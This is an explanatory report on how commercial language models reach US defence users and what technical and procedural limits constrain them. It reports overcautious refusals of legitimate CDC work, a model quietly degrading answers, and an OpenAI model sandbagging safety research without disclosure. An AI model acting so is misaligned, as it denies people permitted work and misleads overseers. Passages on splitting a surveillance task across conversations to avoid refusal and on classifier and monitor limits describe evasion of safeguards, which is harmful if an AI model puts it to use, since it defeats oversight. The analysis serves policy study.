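# Technical and Procedural Limits on Government and Military Use of AI Models, and Responsibility for the Outcomes

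## How AI models reach government and military users

Armed forces have used various kinds of artificial intelligence for decades. Since 2024, US defence and intelligence agencies have also used commercial language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and writes new text in response to a request, called a prompt. The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025, obtains these models from private companies and runs them on government networks, including classified ones. Some of the companies have tried to rule out certain uses, chiefly autonomous killing and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon maintains that it may use a model for anything the law allows, and its dispute with one supplier, Anthropic,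 over this point went to court.

Arguments about who should control an AI model used by a government or military, or who is to blame when it contributes to a wrongful death, tend to rest on assumptions about what each party can do to the model. Several organisations stand between the company that builds a model and the officer who acts on its output, and their powers differ considerably. The fullest public account of these organisations and their powers concerns Anthropic's model, Claude, and comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, the judge set out the facts that neither Anthropic nor the government disputed.

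### From the developer to the commander

A developer trains a model using software that runs text through it, compares its predictions with what actually comes next, and adjusts billions of internal numbers to reduce the error. Later rounds of training reward the kinds of answers the developer wants. Most refusals, or replies that decline to carry out a request, come from these rounds. For example, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the consumer version of ChatGPT will not rank enemy fighters for drone strikes.

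Refusals that suit the public can hinder a government agency's work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to resolve the problem. For national security customers, Anthropic trains separate models under the name Claude Gov. The Pentagon seems to have wanted something similar from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A contract document that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit describes models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer at first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that it was a draft and that the contract in force does not contain the phrase. The document is decent evidence that the Pentagon asked for such models at some stage, but poor evidence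 of what OpenAI delivered.

Developers also run classifiers alongside their models. These separate programs score prompts or outputs for prohibited content and may log, flag or block them. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. The District Court found that Claude Gov has only a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

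The finished model then goes to a host. In a cloud deployment, it runs in a data centre and users reach it over a network. In an edge deployment, it runs on a device in the field, such as a drone, which may have no reliable network connection. Claude reached the Pentagon through partners' platforms, notably that of Palantir, a defence software contractor. Such a contractor connects the model to databases, maps and other software. How the contractor does this matters because a model with access to tools can work as an agent, carrying out a task of many steps without a person directing each one. It can, for example, send an email as well as draft it. The District Court recorded that the risk of mistaken or skewed outputs grows when a model works in this way with little supervision.

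Once the host has the model, Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the deployed model or shut it down. The model also does not change by itself. Each new version is a newly trained model that replaces the old one entirely, so the developer's remaining control over the technology is the choice of whether to supply the next version. A Pentagon memorandum of March 2026 warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation, but in court the government backed away from the claim that the company had any such access. The findings do not establish how much the host's own staff can read, which presumably depends on the contract and the network.

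An agency has to approve a model before anyone there uses it for real work. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version of Claude for security. They also give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises these evaluations. Each approval covers information at a particular level of sensitivity. The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems into Impact Levels: Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified material, Level 6 classified data, and Level 7 top secret and other highly sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). ChatGPT went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it for unclassified work alone, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

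The operator, the analyst or staff officer who types the prompt, sees the prompt and the answer and can stop using the tool at any time, but cannot change the model. Some suppliers may have staff working alongside the operator. A contract amendment published in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) provides for OpenAI to place its own engineers with the military, including in combatant commands, to help staff set up and use the system. The amendment also has a section on "System Oversight", which the government redacted completely. OpenAI may therefore see more of how its models are used than Anthropic does, but the public record does not settle this.

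At the end of the chain, a commander or official receives a summary, a ranked list or a draft plan and decides whether to act on it. Software that offers information or recommendations for a person to accept or reject is called a decision-support system. The commander often has not seen the prompt or the data behind the answer, but has the authority to disregard the result or tell subordinates to stop using the tool. Senior officials can stop its use across a whole agency. In late February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude at once, and officials at the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks. The Pentagon, where Claude was part of many other systems, gave its components 180 days to stop using it.

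The developer may learn of a use only from news reports, or may never learn of it. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. His answer is believable, given what the court found about access to prompts.

Three more terms describe how much control a person has over a system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can stop it in time. People mostly use these terms about weapons, but they apply equally well to office agents. For example, an agent has a human in the loop if it drafts a purchase order and waits for a signature,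 but not if it places the order overnight without one.

### What the models do

Office work is by far the best documented use by number of users. In December 2025, the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to all its personnel for unclassified tasks. It had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). At the end of August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform, and about 3 million people could use them, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Much of the work is routine. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, mentioned rigid forms and formatting talking points to DefenseScoop. A pilot programme announced by the Pentagon in October 2026 is more delicate because it will use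 AI to help manage the classification of sensitive information, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026).

The totals are a poor guide to how much of this use is serious. The Pentagon has counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, but in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official complained of being unable to build agents there at all and said that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems. Another official had required staff to run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. Such a rule will raise the user count whether or not it improves the work.

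The next group of uses is intelligence analysis and planning, where a model might condense hundreds of reports, translate intercepted messages, or compare ways of moving supplies to a port. The Pentagon has said it wants AI for intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's terms for supplying Claude to the Pentagon's partners in January 2026 allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Offensive cyber operations differ from analysis because an agent that breaks into a computer network acts directly, whereas a summary has no effect until someone reads it.

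Support for targeting is the gravest use and the one with the least public information. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran for purposes that included "target identification". That phrase could cover anything from searching old reports for mentions of a building to proposing a list of places to strike, and the responsibility of the person who relied on the model would be quite different in those two cases. Classified models also run inside the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines battlefield data for commanders and targeting staff.

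An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without any further human decision. The uses described above are different. An office assistant has no connection to a weapon. A model that summarises intelligence may shape what a commander believes about an enemy position, but it does not decide whether to attack it. Even when a model proposes targets, a person still approves the strike and another system carries it out. Weapons that need no such approval already exist. The Intercept cites a New York Times report of August 2026 on fully autonomous drones guided by machine-learning software. The only link The Intercept draws between the drones and the chatbot companies is that both depend on Nvidia's chips.

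However, the distinction depends on how engineers have connected the parts, which can change without any change to the model. If an integrator sent a model's list of targets straight to a drone, with no approval step, the same model would become part of an autonomous weapon. The 2025 contracts mention "autonomous systems" among the areas where the companies' models might help. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that this casts doubt on the companies' professed limits. Her inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the term also covers unarmed machines, such as self-flying surveillance drones.

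### From the 2025 agreements to the present suppliers

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and Claude Gov followed in March 2025. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). The contracts that The Intercept later obtained were for prototypes, with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". They also required the companies to brief the Pentagon on their models and take part in simulated exercises, and allowed the Pentagon to share operational threats and plans with the companies.

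Anthropic was then the only one of the four companies with models in the Pentagon's classified work, which it supplied through Palantir. In the autumn of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27, 2026 to accept the clause, and it refused. That day President Trump ordered agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems. OpenAI concluded its own agreement for classified networks the same day. The Pentagon and Anthropic still kept exchanging draft contract language until March 4, when a senior Pentagon official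 wrote that the two sides were "very close", as the District Court recorded. Anthropic sued, and the district court ruled for it in August. In September a divided appeals court upheld a separate exclusion under another statute. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was apparently still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*.

On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI on its classified networks with eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described what they supply as a mixture of proprietary models, open-source models and infrastructure, and said that relying on any one partner had been irresponsible. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight already had authorisation to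 operate on those networks, so the agreements don't show that every company's products are in use there.

The evidence is firmer for two of them. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude, including everything on Maven, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported him as saying that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael was a party to the dispute and not a neutral judge of quality, but his remarks show that ChatGPT and Grok were both in use on Maven by then. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced since then that the move is complete.

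The change of suppliers has not shortened the chain between developer and commander. That chain raises three questions. What limits the use of a model if its developer may be unable to see what users ask of it or to switch it off? Who is responsible for the outcome when a company trained the model, a contractor connected it, an agency approved it and an officer acted on its output? And where the main safeguard is a person who must approve the machine's proposals, does that safeguard still work when the person has forty to review and very little time?

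## The difference between a technical and a procedural constraint

A technical constraint is a limit built into a model or the system around it that works whether or not the user chooses to comply. A procedural constraint is a rule that works only if people follow it, such as a contract term, a law, a directive or an approval step. If a drone's software cannot release a weapon, its operator is under a technical constraint. An order not to release the weapon is a procedural constraint, because the operator could disobey it.

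Computer security specialists draw much the same line. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *technical controls* as safeguards that an information system "primarily" carries out through its own hardware, software or firmware, and *operational controls* as safeguards that people "primarily" carry out. NIST later dropped these categories from its main catalogue of controls because, according to a note in the glossary, it is not always clear which category a control belongs to.

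Most safeguards have several parts, and the same part can constrain people differently. An analyst who cannot switch off a filter is under a technical constraint, while an administrator who could switch it off but has promised not to is under a procedural one. The distinction still holds, but applying it clearly requires specifying which part of a safeguard is in question and whose conduct it limits.

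Legal scholars have argued about this boundary since the 1990s, when Lawrence Lessig popularised the idea that software can regulate conduct as law does, often shortened to "code is law". *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025) argues that a norm guides people only while disobedience is a practical option. One of its examples, from the legal theorist Roger Brownsword, is a golf cart whose satellite navigation keeps it on a set path. The driver cannot leave the path, so there is no rule to obey or disobey. Brownsword concludes that this sort of control is not normative at all, while another theorist, Mireille Hildebrandt, treats it as a different kind of normativity. On either view, the example suggests a useful test, which is that a limit is procedural for anyone who could break it but chooses not to, even if it involves a lot of software.

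### Four tests for any limit

Knowing which kind a limit belongs to does not settle how much protection it gives. Four questions help with that:

1. Whose cooperation does the limit need? The answer may be every user, a few administrators, or nobody.
2. Who can see a breach? A rule is hard to enforce if the only witnesses are the people who broke it.
3. Who can remove the limit? This includes anyone who can replace the whole system with one that lacks it.
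4. What happens when it fails? A limit can fail by letting a prohibited use through or by stopping a permitted one.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit" which the company had no technical means of enforcing. The policy depends on the cooperation of every user and of the officials above them. Only the government and its contractors can see a breach, and if one occurs, the prohibited work goes ahead. The Pentagon could not delete the two disputed restrictions without Anthropic's agreement, but it could stop using Anthropic's models, and it began to do so.

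### Seven limits compared

Several of the safeguards that suppliers and governments rely on are harder to place. The table applies the four tests to seven of them.

| Limit | Whose cooperation it needs | Who can see a breach | Who can remove it | What happens when it fails | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | The host's, to keep running that model | Anyone who can read the prompts and answers | Whoever can retrain or replace the model | The model answers a prohibited request, or refuses a proper one | Technical |
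| Classifier that blocks | The host's, to keep it switched on | Anyone who can read its records, if it detects the breach | Whoever runs it | A prohibited request passes, or a proper one stops | Technical |
| Classifier that only logs | That of someone who reads the log and acts | Anyone with access to the log | Whoever runs it | The request goes ahead and nobody follows it up | Mixed: automatic record, human response |
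| Cloud-only hosting | That of whoever holds the model's files | The host, and the supplier if it runs the servers | Whoever can copy the files elsewhere, or the parties by a new agreement | The model runs on a device beyond the supplier's reach | Mixed: physical location, promise to keep it |
| Supplier engineers on site | The engineers' and the customer's | The engineers, for work the customer lets them see | The customer or the supplier, by withdrawing access or staff | Misuse goes unnoticed, or goes ahead over an objection | Procedural |
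| Approval button that a user cannot skip | Nobody's for the stop; the approver's for the judgement | The log shows the click but not the thought | Whoever administers the software | The approver clicks without reading, and the action proceeds | Mixed: enforced click, unenforced judgement |
| Contractual ban the supplier cannot observe | The customer's and every user's | The customer, or an insider who reports it | The parties, by changing the contract | The use goes ahead and the supplier never hears of it | Procedural |

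A trained refusal counts as a technical constraint because it doesn't depend on the user's restraint. However, a user may be able to get around it by rewording the request, because the model responds to the wording.

The two classifiers may be identical up to the last step. *Legal and Technological Normativity* (Hildebrandt, 2008) describes a similar difference between two smart homes. One blocks the washing machine for the rest of the day once the household has used too much energy, while the other only shows the occupants their energy use, which they are free to ignore. A classifier that only logs is like the display, except that the user may never see the scores. It limits nothing until someone with authority looks at the scores and intervenes. On Claude Gov, that person cannot work for the supplier, which has no access to the scores.

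Engineers on site can pick up context that a classifier cannot. An engineer may know that a unit has just started a new kind of operation, or hear what a summary will be used for. But the customer decides which rooms and projects the engineers can enter, and noticing a misuse does not give them the power to stop it.

The FBI has years of experience with something like the approval button. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. FBI staff may search this material for an American's name only if, among other conditions, they are looking for foreign intelligence. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, includes a history of the FBI's attempts to build that rule into its software. From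 2019 the system required a justification for each search about an American, but users could pick one from a ready-made list. The court that supervises the programme doubted that this did much good. In 2021 the FBI began to require a typed explanation before the user could open the results, but some staff found ways to read them without typing anything. Since September 2023 users have had to write the explanation before they run the search, which closed those routes. Since 2024 an FBI lawyer has also had to approve each such search in advance, except in emergencies.

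In 2021, about 9.4% of the searches that DOJ lawyers reviewed did not meet the legal standard. In the year from April 2024, less than 1% of 9,089 searches about Americans did not meet it. The Inspector General did not try to measure how much any single reform contributed to the improvement, because the FBI also introduced new training, audits and penalties over the same period. In most of the remaining failures, the search differed from what the lawyer had approved, for instance because the user had misspelled a name.

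The software still relies on users to label whether a search concerns an American. Reviewers checked 10,667 searches that users had labelled as not concerning Americans. They found 64 wrong labels, and 57 of those searches had skipped the required approval. Software can make a user fill in a box and wait for a lawyer to click approve, which seems to help, but it cannot ensure that the entry is true or check whether the lawyer thought about the request.

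### The argument from good faith

Many people who worry about military AI want technical constraints because they distrust promises. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, argues that enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls a supplier can maintain after deployment, since a contractor's legal remedies tend to come months or years after the disputed use. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) makes the general point that rules in code take effect before the act, whereas courts and police respond afterwards. The argument runs roughly like this:

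1. A procedural constraint holds only if the people it binds comply.
2. A technical constraint holds whether or not they comply.
3. Some of them will not comply, through malice, haste or ignorance.
4. Therefore a technical constraint gives stronger protection.

The FBI's history supports the claims about procedural constraints and human failings. DOJ reviewers attributed many of the improper searches to a basic misunderstanding of the standard, so a rule can fail badly even when most people mean well. The claim that technical constraints hold regardless of human failings is more doubtful, and so is the inference from these claims to the conclusion.

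A technical constraint does not depend on the operator's good faith, but whoever hosts the model may be able to remove the constraint by turning off a classifier, changing its threshold or loading a different model. Participants in Ethereum, a network for running financial programs, overrode a technical constraint in a similar way. Some of its supporters held that "code is law", meaning that whatever the code allowed was legitimate. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of an investment fund called The DAO and drained much of its money. No single participant could undo this alone, but most of them agreed to alter the shared ledger and return the money. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* treats the episode as the point at which faith in "code is law" declined.

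A customer can also get rid of a technical constraint without altering it. In remarks that Tillipman quotes, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". The safety stack is the trained behaviour, classifiers and monitoring that a supplier runs with its model, and his remark implies that it lasts only as long as the customer tolerates it. If one model refuses a request, a customer with several suppliers can send it to another. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Pentagon's use of several suppliers weakens each company's ability to enforce its own policy.

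A technical constraint is still useful because it reduces the number of people who must act in good faith, from thousands of operators to a small number of administrators and senior officials. This helps guard against a careless analyst or a rogue unit. It helps much less if the institution itself decides to do the forbidden thing, and the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has mostly been about that risk.

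The conclusion that a technical limit gives "stronger protection" also assumes that the limit stops the right things. The commercial version of Claude refused legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and a similar refusal could do far more harm in the middle of a military operation. A procedural constraint leaves room for a person to break the rule in an emergency and answer for it later. Designers can also build an exception into software, as in the FBI's system, where staff may search without prior written approval if they record that the search could help avert a threat to life. But such an exception depends on the user's word, so the system again relies on good faith.

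Someone has to decide what a limit forbids, and if the limit is written in code, they have to decide early. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* observes that a rule in code is always more specific and less flexible than the law it implements, which lets developers build in their own reading of the law. In *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a software agent called Fluffy runs legal rules written as code, one of which is to "stop a person". That might mean warning the person, blocking the way or tackling them, and the code cannot determine which. An engineer who writes a classifier for "mass surveillance" must likewise choose how many people make a mass and whether a summary of existing records counts as surveillance.

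*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Australian commentators who conclude that a rule is easy to turn into software only if it spells out exactly what to do. They think a person still has to decide where a rule calls for judgement. *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law* (2022) reports the legal scholar Laurence Diver's argument that designers of code must establish a rule's legitimacy while they are designing it, because there is little scope to reinterpret the code afterwards. The Pentagon's agreements appear to leave this undone. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if a supplier's safety stack blocked a use that the contract's "any lawful use" standard permits, and the published language contains no answer.

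### Limits on purpose and limits on capability

Suppose an analyst gives a model a file of phone location records and asks for a summary of where each phone spent its nights in May. If the phones belong to members of a foreign militia, this may be ordinary foreign intelligence. If they belong to people who attended a protest in Ohio, it may be forbidden domestic surveillance. The prompt could be identical in both cases, and the file might contain only device numbers and coordinates. Even coordinates inside the United States would not show which case it was, because foreign agents travel.

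The origin of the records also matters. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Carpenter v. United States*, law enforcement has generally needed probable cause to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. Yet the same type of information on millions of Americans is openly for sale, according to a declassified report that advisers wrote for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2022), and intelligence agencies treat it as publicly available and may buy it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes an amended contract that forbids "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with purchased data, and says that nobody may use the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance. A classifier cannot determine a user's intention from a spreadsheet, and Tillipman points out that such wording can make compliance depend on how someone characterises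 a use rather than on its effect.

Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011), in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, worked out how far an auditor can get with a rule about purpose. Their example is a hospital doctor who sends a patient's X-ray to a private practice that the doctor also owns. The doctor may want a diagnosis, which privacy law allows, or may want the fee. The paper defines purpose through planning: an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. It represents the doctor's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible states, available actions, the probability *t* of moving from one state to another after an action, and a reward *r* for how well each action serves the purpose. A strategy *σ* picks an action in every state. Its value, starting from state *q*, is:

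V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ Σ t(q, σ(q))(q′) · V(σ, q′)

The sum runs over every possible next state *q′*, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The auditor finds the strategies with the highest value for each permitted purpose and discards those with redundant steps. If none of the remaining strategies could have produced the recorded actions, the doctor broke the rule. This would happen if the diagnosis was already obvious from the X-ray, so sending it on contributed nothing.

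If a permitted strategy does fit the record, the auditor learns much less, because a doctor who wanted the fee might have acted the same way. An auditor can therefore sometimes prove a breach but can never be sure of the purpose. The method also assumes that people plan well, so an auditor using it might condemn an honest analyst who works clumsily. A classifier is in a weaker position than the auditor, since it normally assesses a request or a conversation without information about what the analyst did before or will do with the answer. A supplier could require users to state their purpose, but that would only add another form for them to fill in.

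A limit on capability avoids this problem because it concerns what the system can do, not why anyone wants it done. For example, a model may have no connection to a weapon or no access to a certain database. An inspector can check such a limit by examining the system, without knowing the user's intentions. The Defense Intelligence Agency's handling of location data shows how an agency can partly replace a limit on the purpose of a search with a limit on capability. Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans' phone location data* reports that the agency told Congress in 2021 that it received global data that the vendor had not labelled as US or foreign. The agency moved the points inside the United States to a separate database and required approval from its lawyers, its oversight office and senior leaders before anyone could search there. It had granted permission five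 times in two and a half years. The separation controlled what an ordinary analyst could reach, so reviewers had to consider purpose in only a handful of cases. The FBI made a simpler change of the same sort. Its searches used to include Section 702 data by default, and according to the Department of Justice users must now opt in.

A capability limit is effective only to the extent that it removes something the harm depends on. OpenAI argues that its Pentagon agreement could not lead to fully autonomous weapons, partly because the agreement allows only cloud hosting and, it says, such weapons would need a model running on the device itself. That is plausible for a drone that loses its signal, but a weapon with a dependable link could take instructions from a data centre. A more exact limit would be to have no connection between the model's output and a weapon's controls. Even then, an officer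 could read coordinates off one screen and type them into another. Capability limits also block good uses, which is why customers resist them.

Research on verifying AI agreements between states follows the same division. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out ways to check any rule that can be stated as a measurable property of models, data or code. It describes six layers of checking. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, so half of the scheme relies on people telling or finding out the truth. The technical layers will probably remain open to evasion until researchers make substantial progress.

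Other proposals also provide evidence without fully establishing compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could issue receipts showing that a safeguard, such as one against military use, was in place while a model ran. The receipt would confirm that the safeguard was present, but not that it had recognised every military request. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of how a cluster of chips was used, and leaves assessing compliance to a later stage.

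Baker and colleagues focus on work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and they warn that most of their methods may miss small uses. One analyst's summary of a few hundred phones is a very small use. Whether a technical rule, once verified, achieves the policy behind it is a separate problem that they consider unsolved. For example, an inspector might confirm that a model has no connection to the database of Americans' locations, but an analyst with permission to search that database could still paste the records into a prompt.

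## What technical constraints enforce in government and classified systems

Suppliers can place technical limits on a government's use of a model in four main ways: by how they train it, by running classifiers and monitoring alongside it, by controlling the next version, and by controlling where it runs and who has access. The public record describes two arrangements in enough detail to compare: Anthropic's Claude Gov, and the deployment of OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed to in February 2026.

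The evidence about Claude Gov is better than the evidence about OpenAI's system. It comes mostly from declarations by two Anthropic executives, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California treated as undisputed because the government did not challenge them, though it had every reason to. The declarations are still one party's description of its own product. The account of OpenAI's system comes from a post the company published the day after signing. The two companies also had opposite incentives. Anthropic needed to show a court that it could not interfere with a military operation, while OpenAI was trying to persuade the public that it could prevent misuse.

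| | Claude Gov, as the court found | OpenAI's classified deployment, by its own account |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Separate models for national security users | Safety-trained models, none with "guardrails off" |
| Monitoring | Records a risk score for each prompt and cannot block | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| What the supplier can see | Neither the prompts nor the scores | Enough to verify that its red lines hold |
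| Where it runs | Platforms run by the Pentagon and its contractors | Cloud only, with no copies on devices in the field |
| Supplier's role after delivery | Answers feedback; cannot access, alter or shut down the model | Runs the safety stack and provides cleared staff |

### Training and unwanted refusals

Trained refusals are part of the model, so they work even on a network that the developer cannot see. Once Claude Gov is running, they are Anthropic's only safeguard that could stop a request. But the court found that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which suggests that neither side regarded the training as a dependable barrier to autonomous killing or mass surveillance.

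One weakness is that a model evaluates a request by the text it receives. An analyst who wanted to build profiles of thousands of Americans could ask a model to match two tables by device number, then to write a program that adds home addresses, then to summarise each row in a sentence. If the analyst made these ordinary office requests in separate conversations, each would contain little that would lead the model to refuse.

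The developer controls training until it delivers the model, although customers have some influence. Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that it had built the models based on feedback from government users and had given them the same safety testing as its other models.

The commercial model's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 were the opposite kind of failure. The court order does not describe the refused prompts. They may have concerned biology, a subject that a public health agency can hardly avoid. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic restricts its newer commercial model, Claude Fable 5, on that subject. Anthropic said it acted promptly once it knew of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable in a way that suited the CDC's "mission and expertise". Government lawyers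 later cited the incident repeatedly in their case against the company, but the court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution.

On September 8, 2026, The Intercept revealed that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". The request has led to a dispute over what OpenAI agreed to. The quoted phrase is in a contract document labelled P00003, which expanded the prototype agreement of July 2025. The document lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's deliverables, and defines these as national security models with minimal refusal rates. It does not specify which requests the Pentagon wanted the models to stop refusing.

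There is decent evidence that this was the final text. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A separate paper, which both parties signed on February 6, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer acting for the Pentagon also confirmed that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation. Some days later, the lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the right one would follow, but gave no firm date.

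OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI. That would be true even if a superseded contract had contained the phrase, whereas Evans said OpenAI had never agreed to such language. Evans's account is plausible, since officials do sometimes release the wrong file, but it doesn't explain the lawyer's first answer. The signed text would settle the matter, but neither side gave it to The Intercept. The February 27 contract update has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything beneath it.

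Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could mean that, but a refusal rate does not show which requests a model refuses. If ten prompts in every million were prohibited, a model that refused only those ten would have a refusal rate of 0.001%, which is minimal. A model that refused nothing would also have a minimal refusal rate. A contract with separate targets for permitted and prohibited requests would be much more informative.

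Fable 5 had a safeguard for some work on AI development that, unlike a refusal, was invisible to the user. According to Fortune, the model would still answer, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness." Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said it did not want foreign adversaries to improve their AI at the expense of the United States. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't, and by the next day Anthropic had changed course, as a second article in Fortune (2026) reported. Nothing in the court's findings suggests that Claude Gov had a hidden safeguard of this kind.

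A model may also underperform without anyone intending it to. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Military buyers therefore have reason to worry about the same problem.

The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, raised a similar worry in March. In Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon's supply chain, a top official says*, he complained that Claude has "a different policy preference" built into it, which could leave soldiers with ineffective equipment. In court, the government identified no instance of Anthropic trying to interfere with its operations, and Anthropic said that its government customers had only praised Claude's performance. But praise is weak evidence against a fault that users would have trouble noticing. Comparing the model's work with that of people and other models on the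 same tasks is a better check.

### Classifiers and monitoring

A classifier is separate from the model, so its operator can update it without retraining the model, for example to recognise a wording that users have found gets past it. The monitor on Claude Gov cannot block anything, which limits what it can prevent. Its risk scores could help an investigator reconstruct a breach, but only if someone in the government or at a contractor looks at them. The court's findings do not establish whether anyone does.

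OpenAI says it runs its classifiers itself and can therefore "independently verify" that the Pentagon is not crossing the company's red lines. If that is accurate, it is the most important difference between the two designs, because a supplier that can see breaches has some chance of enforcing its terms.

Even a good classifier creates a lot of work for reviewers. In an invented example, a network handles 1,000,000 prompts a day, of which 10 are prohibited. The classifier detects 90% of the prohibited prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On an average day, it flags 9 prohibited prompts and about 1,000 legitimate ones. Reviewing these at two minutes each takes roughly 34 hours, more than four people can work in an eight-hour day.

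The share of flags that are real breaches is:

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *d* is the detection rate, *p* is the proportion of prompts that are prohibited, and *f* is the false alarm rate. With the figures above, the result is about 0.9%, so a reviewer would read more than a hundred legitimate prompts for every prohibited one. The result is this low because breaches are rare, not because the classifier is bad. A stricter threshold would shorten the queue but miss more prohibited prompts. If it reduced false alarms to 0.01% and detection to 50%, reviewers would have about 105 flags and three and a half hours of work, but they would never see half of the prohibited prompts. If the original classifier blocked prompts instead of flagging them, it would stop about 1,000 legitimate requests every day.

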